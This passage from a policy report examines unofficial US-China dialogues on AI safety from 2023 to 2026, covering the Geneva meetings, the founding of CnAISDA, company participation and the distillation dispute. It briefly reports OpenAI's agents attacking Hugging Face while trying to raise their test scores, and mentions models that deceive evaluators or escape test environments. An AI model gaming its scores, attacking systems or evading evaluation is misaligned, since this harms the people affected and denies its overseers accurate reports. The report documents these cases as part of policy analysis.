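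Sarah Beran told KPBS about floating terms for renewed military talks through track two. Her account is better evidence of influence because she was in government and used the channel herself. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to restore the talks, which China had broken off fifteen months earlier.

In this case the ideas came from officials, and the unofficial meetings carried them. Kelman and his successors had a more ambitious hope, that private participants would work out a proposal their governments hadn't thought of. Still, the Americans must have expected their suggestions to reach Chinese officials, or they wouldn't have made them.

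Beran didn't say how the Chinese side responded or which ideas survived the official negotiation. Both governments also had other reasons to resume contact, such as the unanswered emergency call during the 2023 balloon crisis. Beran has an interest in the reputation of these meetings because, according to KPBS, she was the incoming president of the National Committee, which runs several of them. But she is easier to believe because she made a modest claim and attributed the agreement itself to formal negotiation.

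A government can use track two in this way only when it has something to say. A dialogue with excellent Chinese contacts can't help much if nobody in Washington gives the American participants a message or asks what they heard.

### Geneva in 2024

The official session in Geneva in May 2024 should have benefited from unofficial preparation. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had five years of experience, and a month earlier Hass and Kahl had published a list of subjects for the two governments to discuss. They suggested starting with military AI and the risk of accidental escalation. They also wanted officials to discuss the development of dangerous pathogens, deepfakes that interfere in the other country's politics, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids. They saw "considerable opportunity" for the official and unofficial tracks to inform each other.

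The two governments still arrived with different expectations, which was Hass's complaint in the Brookings podcast.

The choice of delegates showed the mismatch. Asia Society noted that a technology specialist from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than from the ministry's arms control department. Beijing seems to have treated the session mainly as a matter of US relations.

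The two governments even gave their talks different names. The White House announced talks on "AI risk and safety", while the Chinese foreign ministry reported the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. Under the broader title, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably complain about chip controls, which an American could reasonably consider off topic.

The Carnegie Endowment recalled that the Americans had sent technical experts to the Geneva session, but Asia Society wrote that the talks there sorely lacked technical expertise and that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel. Both accounts may be right if a few specialists accompanied a delegation that had little authority over frontier models.

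Unofficial participants could suggest subjects, but they couldn't choose the delegates or settle the agenda. Sun and Zhang propose that the governments authorise an unofficial meeting beforehand to compare expectations. Such a meeting might have exposed the mismatch in time, but it wouldn't have given Beijing a stronger reason to negotiate. If Gewirtz is right that Chinese leaders agreed to discuss AI because they saw little downside, their diplomats could be satisfied with attending and complaining about export controls.

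The channel ended after the change of administration in January 2025. Asia Society said this was mainly because the channel relied on generalists rather than institutions with the technical capacity and authority to deal with frontier models. An unofficial dialogue that had spent years getting to know the people in that channel would have had to start again with their successors.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

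Ideas can also reach a government through people who gain a semi-official position. In February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traced CnAISDA's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

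Several of the people behind the new association had regularly taken part in unofficial talks, where they spent years hearing foreign experts' concerns and explaining their own. Andrew Yao co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Xue Lan had signed two of its first three statements. Fu Ying, who publicly championed the association, leads the Tsinghua center that convenes the dialogue with Brookings.

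But they had many other opportunities to learn about safety institutes. Chinese scientists had been worrying about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an advisory committee that Xue chaired produced ethical norms for China's science ministry, including that AI must always remain under human control.

The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from other governments. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at a Beijing conference, where several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese equivalent. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai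 then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming the role.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted China to take part in global discussions. The experts had ideas and foreign contacts that the state could use for its own purposes. This makes the case a good example of how ideas can pass from experts to the state in China, but it doesn't show that the leadership had come to share the experts' fears. Oliver Guest, a co-author, also co-wrote the guide for organisers of AI safety dialogues, so he had some reason to hope that the contacts had mattered, but he and his colleagues were frank about how little the association could do.

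CnAISDA had no identifiable staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests models. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, although some of its members run tests. Fu said the association was established with government support but did not say which part of the government provided it. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

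Singer and his co-authors saw a possible sign of wider influence in a study session on AI that the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Xi repeated those three measures in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The leadership has evidently kept the language but has been slower to create institutions. Asia Society found in 2026 that China still had no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier risks.

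Technical standards may be a more practical route. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that a new working group on AI safety standards was led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, which belongs to CnAISDA. A standard that tells developers how to test for loss of control could change what engineers do, even if ministers never discuss the subject. But when Sheehan asked people involved in revising a Chinese risk framework in 2025 what its new passages on safety meant, they told him that the subject was on the agenda and that they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

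Foreign ideas also reached China through official meetings. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to set risk thresholds for their models. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry later published its own version of these commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Anyone who credits unofficial dialogues with changing Chinese policy has to separate their influence from that of such summits, which many of the same people followed or attended.

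### What former officials think talks can achieve

Officials have little reason to take up an idea they expect to fail. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 people which subjects government talks could handle. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in unofficial dialogues or on AI safety.

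They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks go wrong. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

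Kimmel then combined feasibility and value. The leading topics were:

- the use of current or near-future models to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Only the last of these had passed 50 per cent among the former officials. The others must rank among the leading topics because respondents thought them valuable, because the second group was optimistic about them, or both. Software repair, the other topic the former officials considered feasible, was not among the leading topics, probably because respondents thought it less valuable. Nuclear risk may look feasible largely because Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on it.

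The sample is too small to support precise conclusions. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than 0.4 points. Kimmel wrote that the two favoured topics barely "eked out" their result, so one respondent might have changed which topics passed.

He also drew the former officials from his own professional contacts, and the second group from his contacts and their referrals. Diplomats who worked together may have learned the same lessons from the same failed negotiations. All seven were Americans no longer in office, so their answers can't show what Chinese officials or the people now running the talks would consider feasible.

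If the pattern is real, organisers should spend less time persuading officials that AI is dangerous. The former officials accepted that cooperation would be valuable but doubted that talks with China could deliver it. They would probably learn more from a modest arrangement that had worked, such as Chinese and American testers exchanging results on schedule for a year, than from another list of dangers.

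### Who would have to listen

An idea from a dialogue needs an official who can understand it and has the power to act on it. Asia Society says neither government has an institution with both the expertise and the authority to deal with frontier AI, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Xiao used the same words for it in September.

In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing frontier models. It works with companies under voluntary agreements and has no power to stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new leader four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Two months later the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

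Other American agencies each have part of what is needed. The National Security Agency has greater influence and strong technical skills, but an intelligence agency is an awkward participant in early talks with China. Nuclear specialists at the Energy Department have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, and that experience would help in discussing nuclear and radiological risks. An American who returns from a dialogue with a proposal on loss of control might have to brief four or five offices, none of which could approve it alone.

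China's foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads and where Fu Ying is honorary dean. Dialogue participants therefore have a good way to get ideas to the ministry. But the ministry can't direct the internet regulator, the economic planners, the security services or the armed forces. A Chinese participant could explain American concerns perfectly to receptive diplomats and still have no effect on how Chinese companies test their models.

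Putting the 2026 talks under the trade negotiators has complicated this further. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI policy, as Asia Society pointed out, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate with many other agencies. The contacts the military-AI group built at the Pentagon can still pass a paper along, but the group would now also need to know people who work for Bessent or Vice Premier He Lifeng. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue may be better placed, because it covers trade and AI together.

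Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with unofficial dialogues than its predecessors. KPBS didn't name them or say how they measured engagement. Former Biden officials would have fewer contacts in government after the election, so part of what they noticed may be their own loss of access. Still, Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the dialogues need some support from both governments. He said they can buy time and prepare the ground but can't fill a "vacuum" of leadership.

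American neglect of Chinese experts goes back at least to Biden's presidency. Asia Society wrote that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community at international meetings, including the Bletchley Park summit during his term. CnAISDA was designed to talk to such officials. The US government has also put a CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, so even an interested American official would have to be careful about working with it.

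### What the 2026 dialogue took up

Two years after Geneva, the two governments still used different names for the same dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' September agreement, said the two sides would exchange views on "risks and benefits". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the White House described the outcome in similar terms but said the leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence".

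Most of the subjects on the official agenda had come up in unofficial talks first. The table compares them with one proposal that the governments haven't publicly adopted.

| Subject | Earlier unofficial work | Official result in 2026 | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | The International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed an international contingency plan in 2024 and shared cyber warnings in April 2026 | Agreement to set up a channel | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face |
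| Testing before release | The same group called for it in Shanghai in 2025 | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods | Tests that American agencies and companies already run |
| Human control of military AI | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human oversight by 2024 | Bessent reported an agreement; no written text | The leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks on AI data centres | The digital economy group proposed a mutual ban in 2025 | No announced agreement | None needed |

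The governments took up broad ideas that they could have found almost anywhere. Adopting the proposed ban on attacking data centres would have been much stronger evidence that ideas from the talks had reached them, because the proposal was specific and came from an identifiable group. The ban would also have required each government to give up an option it might want in a conflict.

Similar timing can also mislead. Xiao published a proposal for emergency contact points on 3 September 2026, and Bessent proposed an alert system to the Chinese side on 20 September. By then, the summer's incidents had made some kind of hotline an obvious suggestion, so the timing doesn't show that the Chinese scholar's idea reached the American government.

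Other parts of the agenda were circulating in public. In May, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the two governments should focus on working-level conversations about testing for safety risks. When Bessent spoke in November of exchanging testing methods, his staff could have got the idea from a podcast, CAISI or a private dialogue.

The agreement on military AI is too vague to trace to the dialogues. In an interview quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then chose the targets by itself, that would break the first version of the rule but not necessarily the second. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is vaguer and no easier to trace, since the science ministry's norms had used almost the same words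 in 2021. The glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue addresses this kind of ambiguity, but Bessent's remarks show no sign of its influence.

The official dialogue's return is best explained by events outside the unofficial dialogues. Gewirtz linked the Trump administration's change of mind directly to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced officials that the danger was real. Sheehan's impression was that the push to discuss the subject came from the Americans. Xiao wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose much of it. She also noted that unofficial groups were already discussing many of the technical issues, and blamed politics for the lack of progress.

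The governments had left the details open, and unofficial groups could still contribute to them. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement on a channel defined an incident, whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as one, and who would sit at each end of the channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, again raised the problem from the Green-Land exercise, with AI agents breaking into the other country's infrastructure.

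The Shenzhen summit didn't visibly settle these questions. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If an official definition of an incident appears, researchers could compare it with the drafts on accident investigation that the military-AI group was finishing in 2024, provided the group publishes them. If both texts contained the same unusual provision, that would be decent evidence that ideas had passed from the talks to the governments.

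They would also need to check the dates, because the governments influence the talks too. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to engage. Before the September summit, Beran told KPBS that the National Committee was considering how to use whatever the two presidents said as the starting point for its next meeting.

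## What happened when companies joined the talks

There are only a few cases for testing whether a dialogue with company staff changes practice sooner, as hoped, than one that has to persuade two governments. The best known is a pair of meetings in Geneva in 2023, and almost everything public about them comes from one newspaper article.

### Geneva, 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva the previous July and October. Other outlets retold the story with the same outline. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The group specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology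 Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions that have not been publicly named.

The headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's retelling, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, is misleading because the large Chinese AI companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend. The meetings couldn't show whether engineers at rival firms would recognise each other's failures, because only one side is known to have sent people from such firms.

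The claim that governments knew about the talks is less certain, because it rests on one anonymous negotiator. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the organisers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost wrote that the meetings had those governments' support, which is a much stronger claim. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance, but that is general policy and doesn't confirm that Beijing approved these talks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

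The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, and more investment in safety research. Their long-term aim was to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One person familiar with the talks argued that the world can't set standards for AI safety unless this group agrees, and that others would follow if it did. Chinese developers did not take part, and this argument is a good reason to invite them.

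Firstpost reported that the talks contributed to discussions at the UN Security Council in July 2023 and at the British AI summit that November. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has identified a proposal that began in Geneva and was raised at either event. Some evidence also suggests that the talks didn't influence Chinese diplomats. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when officials held their own session in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to four people who were there. Either the Chinese experts hadn't passed on what the developers told them or the diplomats weren't persuaded. The organisers planned further talks on how to make AI systems respect laws and social norms, but no later round is publicly known.

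Keeping the talks secret left the companies open to criticism once the story came out. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, retold it for a conservative American outlet as covert dealings with a university backed by the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic hadn't always needed such secrecy. In December 2023, representatives of Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft Research Asia were guests at a session on frontier AI safety at a conference that Tsinghua co-organised. Concordia AI chaired the session and published a summary.

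### Company names on joint statements

The IDAIS statements left a clearer record. The company executives who signed the red lines in Beijing in March 2024 included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai. IAPS noted the corporate signatures because it knew of fewer warnings from the leaders of Chinese AI companies. The lists in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* cover several meetings and also include Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

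A chief executive's signature is more informative than most because chief executives can order their companies to act on it. But the Beijing signatories set no timetable, and an executive could endorse the red lines without changing any releases. It can also be unclear whom a signatory speaks for, as with Bowman, who is listed as both an Anthropic employee and a professor at New York University.

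### The industry members of October 2025

Business was much better represented at the digital economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. Five of the eight American delegates worked for companies, investors or a trade association. They included an executive of the insurer Chubb, an adviser to the investment firm Vista Equity Partners, and a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies. The Chinese delegation also had several members from industry, but neither delegation list includes anyone from a company that builds frontier models.

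The agreed text, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published, is the best available evidence of what a group like this asks for. Many of its recommendations would help business:

- permits for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment when the use has no bearing on national security, in place of broad restrictions;
- a process for taking companies and technologies off control lists;
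- faster border clearance for civilian goods such as rare earths and semiconductors;
- joint projects in the United States with Chinese battery and robotics companies.

The participants called a full separation of the two economies "unbearable". The IDAIS signatories, most of them academics, have not asked for looser export controls. One would expect this difference if company members steer a dialogue toward their own interests, but the two groups also discuss different subjects. A meeting on the digital economy would have discussed export controls whoever attended, and the published text doesn't show who proposed what.

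On safety, the delegates thought the two countries could soon make their evaluation methods "interoperable", meaning that each country would keep its own tests but could interpret the other's results. Testers would have to agree on what a test measures and how to report the score, but not on when a model is too dangerous to release, which is a harder question that governments may want to decide for themselves.

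The delegates also wanted future dialogues to include AI companies, so that officials wouldn't lose touch with the industry. They proposed a separate dialogue on loss of control that would be "not subject to bilateral pressures", but nobody has announced one.

### From a signature in Seoul to a staged release

Zhipu AI is the closest example of a company moving from talks to practice. Two months after Zhang signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't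 keep it below that level.

The timing suggests that the unofficial meeting in Beijing influenced Zhipu's decision to sign, but Zhipu also had a commercial reason. Signing alongside OpenAI and Google was good publicity for a young company that wanted foreign customers. The summit's host governments had invited Zhipu, and companies from several countries signed the same text, so the Beijing meeting may have made no difference.

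Western signatories have a mixed record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind before they signed, so the promise can't have prompted them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which is good evidence that a public promise with a date can change what a company does. Compliance worldwide was still patchy later that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and none of the Chinese signatories had kept the commitments. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist a month before the deadline, which may have weakened the company's interest in a promise made to foreign governments, though Zhipu hasn't said so.

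DeepSeek was among the companies that signed the Chinese version of these commitments in December 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a slightly expanded version, with more about international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek was not among the signatories this time. It may have objected to the additions, or have been too busy or too wary of publicity to sign.

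Although DeepSeek was absent from the talks, it has worked on a related safety problem. Concordia AI's October 2026 newsletter covered its work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their test scores when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI and DeepSeek have a closely related problem. The newsletter also reported that, that autumn, Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models got new limits on offensive hacking.

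Chinese companies have also become somewhat more open about testing. Five of ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results with at least one release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The earlier figure was three of 13. However, the two counts cover different sets of companies, and the later one could include a developer that reported results for only one of several models.

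The dialogues probably deserve little credit for these changes, because Chinese researchers can learn a great deal from Western papers and software that they can download without attending. At an event described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, presentations displayed the logos of METR, Redwood Research and the British AI Security Institute as inspiration, and many Chinese safety papers closely resembled Western ones. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report. Shanghai AI Lab tested models with software that the British institute had built.

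Government pressure is another explanation, particularly for the staged release. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, people familiar with the meetings told Reuters (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). Z.ai may have released GLM-5.3 cautiously out of concern for safety, because of those meetings, or because American companies had started to limit access to their own strongest models.

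### Two governments against a slower pace

When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, Chinese critics focused on what he wanted from Washington. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. On 13 September, a Global Times editorial said the true agenda was "to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper also warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control, as quoted in TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

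On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The same day Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported. Chinese state media attacked the plan for the opposite reason, that it would hold China back. A company employee who brought the plan to an unofficial dialogue would have struggled to find an ally in either government.

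China Daily, another state newspaper, gave the most detailed reply. It called the plan a "coordinated play" to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. It also compared the three American companies to a club that writes its rules before it announces the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the reply at length. China Daily supported the planned official talks and said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

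These replies are relevant to one worry about including companies, that Chinese listeners will mistake a company's view for American policy. China Daily distinguished the companies' interests from the government's, describing the companies as responding partly to regulatory pressure from Washington. But its writers follow American politics professionally, and a Chinese engineer at her first dialogue might be less careful.

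Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Trivium, thought that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). An AI safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published that September supports her view. It lists much the same dangers the companies had named, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, pointed out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is only guidance, although it recommends that developers check safety during training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no Chinese rule gives an outside evaluator the continuing access that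 Amodei proposed.

Chinese developers had their own reasons for not slowing down. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), they are also trying to use AI to build better AI, but they have less computing power and think progress is still far from the point where it could run out of control. A company that believes this and trails its American rivals would lose sales by slowing down and gain little safety.

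Chinese readers had been more welcoming earlier in the year. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential technology account on the social network WeChat faithfully and earnestly summarised a long essay on the risks of AI that Amodei published in January. That essay also opposed selling chips to China, so the chip demands can't fully explain the hostility in September. The January response came from technology bloggers, while the September response came from government spokesmen and state newspapers. Another difference is that the September essay proposed something that would need China's agreement.

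The summit later that month didn't change either government's position. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Neither side agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Yet officials were discussing protective measures with China while the president rejected them in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An OpenAI executive had also settled for less than a joint slowdown, describing communication between the two countries as just a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

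The episode is a better test of public campaigning than of dialogue, because no Chinese developer is known to have seen the plan before Amodei published it. A Chinese participant in a private meeting could have warned him that readers in Beijing would focus on the passages about chips. He might have kept those passages anyway, since he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he could have published the safety proposals separately.

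### Accusations of copying

American developers and their government have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. American companies object when a competitor does it in breach of their terms of service, and warn that the copy may lack the original's safeguards against dangerous uses.

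The accusations multiplied in 2026. OpenAI told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American work. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting retold in LB.ua's *OpenAI Anthropic і Google обєднуються для боротьби з копіюванням ШІ-моделей китайськими компаніями* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended industry contact with Chinese companies in 2025. The forum had been an obvious place for that contact, but it was now helping its members detect copying by Chinese companies.

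In September the Trump administration threatened sanctions. Chinese critics have answered that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice and a sign that Washington wants technological dominance, as Schaefer explained on the Trivium China Podcast. The two sides are arguing about trade and theft, but engineers could also treat copying as a safety problem and study how to preserve a model's refusals when another model is trained on its outputs. However, a Chinese engineer who described her company's experience with this could give her accusers evidence.

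The clearest sign of harm came in July 2026, when Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip. At the time, the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Observers saw the refusal as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). But the companies might have refused even without the accusation. The advisers worked for a legislature that could impose sanctions, which made them unusual dialogue partners, and Beijing was discussing tighter control of its AI technology that month.

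Expert dialogues continued. Samm Sacks told KPBS that the sessions she attended that summer gave her "a sense of shared vulnerability", despite the accusations of theft and the dispute over chips. She also thought the disagreements had made the usefulness of such meetings uncertain. The two governments then agreed to their own dialogue within weeks of the sanctions threat.

Some contact with companies also continued. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees (Maxwell, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, 2026). They discussed China's approach to AI safety and the possibility of a coordinated international slowdown (Focal News, *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco*, 2026). Chinese state newspapers had condemned Amodei's version of that idea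 only a month earlier, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

As in Geneva, no leading Chinese developer took part in the visit. OpenAI's staff met Chinese safety specialists, who don't train frontier models and can't make commitments for companies that do. No private safety meeting between engineers from a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one has come to light in 2025 or 2026. Chinese experts have pointed to encouraging parallels, such as the heads of Google DeepMind and DeepSeek both speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence (Tsinghua CISS), but similar public statements don't show that the two executives have talked to each other.

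The distillation dispute has therefore probably made an already rare kind of meeting harder to arrange, without visibly damaging the expert dialogues. Organisers could check this against their own records. If Chinese company staff accepted invitations less often after April 2026 while Chinese academics accepted as often as before, the accusations would be a likely cause, although Beijing's new controls would be another.

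### Predictions and results

The arguments for and against giving companies a seat predicted several effects. The cases so far bear on them unevenly.

| Predicted effect | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers explain failures that outsiders can't | Staff attended in Geneva, but nobody published technical details | Conjecture |
| Companies change their practice without a treaty | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon met the deadline set in Seoul | Observed after a government summit, not after an unofficial dialogue |
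| Engineers at rival firms recognise the same problems | Similar research on reward hacking; staff of StepFun and Anthropic on IDAIS's lists | Plausible; no known meeting to test it |
| Commercial interests shape the agenda | Requests for looser controls in the 2025 digital economy text | Consistent with the prediction, but the subject may explain it |
| Listeners mistake a company's view for its government's | China Daily told them apart | Not observed |
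| Company promises don't last | DeepSeek signed in 2024 but not in 2025; Chinese signatories missed the Seoul deadline | Observed |

The two clearest results come from public promises, which outsiders can check. A private meeting could have changed an engineer's mind in 2023 without outsiders knowing, so the lack of visible results from the Geneva talks is only weak evidence that they failed. Organisers could make the next talks easier to judge by asking each company to name one practice it will review after the meeting, such as how it reports an agent's escape from a test, and to tell the others six months later what it decided.

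## What participants can say without revealing secrets or breaking the law

An engineer who tells other participants in a dialogue how her company reports escaped agents risks helping a rival and breaking a law. A disclosure can carry one risk without the other. For example, if she says that an unreleased model can take over a corporate network, an export lawyer might not object because she gives no technical instructions, but her government might badly want that kept secret.

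### Two ways to help a rival

Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams addressed the first worry in a May 2024 brief on topics for unofficial dialogues, published by IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. They asked which agenda topics could be harmful to discuss, and set aside the risk of spying around a meeting.

One harm is proliferation, where participants pass on knowledge that helps a rival build systems with more offensive or dual-use abilities (useful for both civilian and military purposes). People who only want to discuss safety can do this by accident, because some safety methods also make a system more capable. Guest and Williams give the example of training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people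 prefer answers that refuse to help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse. But it also gets better at following instructions in general, which makes it more useful to an army.

The other harm is unintended capabilities disclosure, or revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's AI systems are. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing what her company invests in. A rival who learned that the AI systems running important infrastructure were fragile would know what to attack. A government might also act more boldly once it knew what its rival could do.

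Participants can reveal a capability without mentioning it. If an engineer says her company has started red teaming its models for a particular danger, listeners may infer that the models are close to posing it. A participant who keeps urging regulators to deal with AI-designed pathogens first may lead others to think she has seen something alarming in an unreleased model. The listeners could be wrong, so Guest and Williams suggest debriefs to help participants notice when they have a skewed picture of the other side.

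### Safer subjects

Guest and Williams looked for valuable subjects that participants can discuss without revealing unpublished information about technical details or capabilities. The table gives their main suggestions.

| Subject | Why the risk is low | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices, such as outside audits | General lessons don't require technical secrets, and some practices protect secrets | Saying that a company has just adopted a practice |
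| National regulation | Laws and regulators are mostly public | Explaining which dangers seem most urgent, using unreleased models |
| International institutions and red lines | These concern rules, not how to build systems | Citing private experiments |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Knowing a norm for publishing research doesn't make it easier to evade | Describing how a company secures its model weights |
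| How disasters could happen | Published research gives participants enough to discuss | Describing failures of unreleased systems |
| Some technical safety methods, such as detecting unusual behaviour | They add little to what a system can do | Details specific to one company's system |
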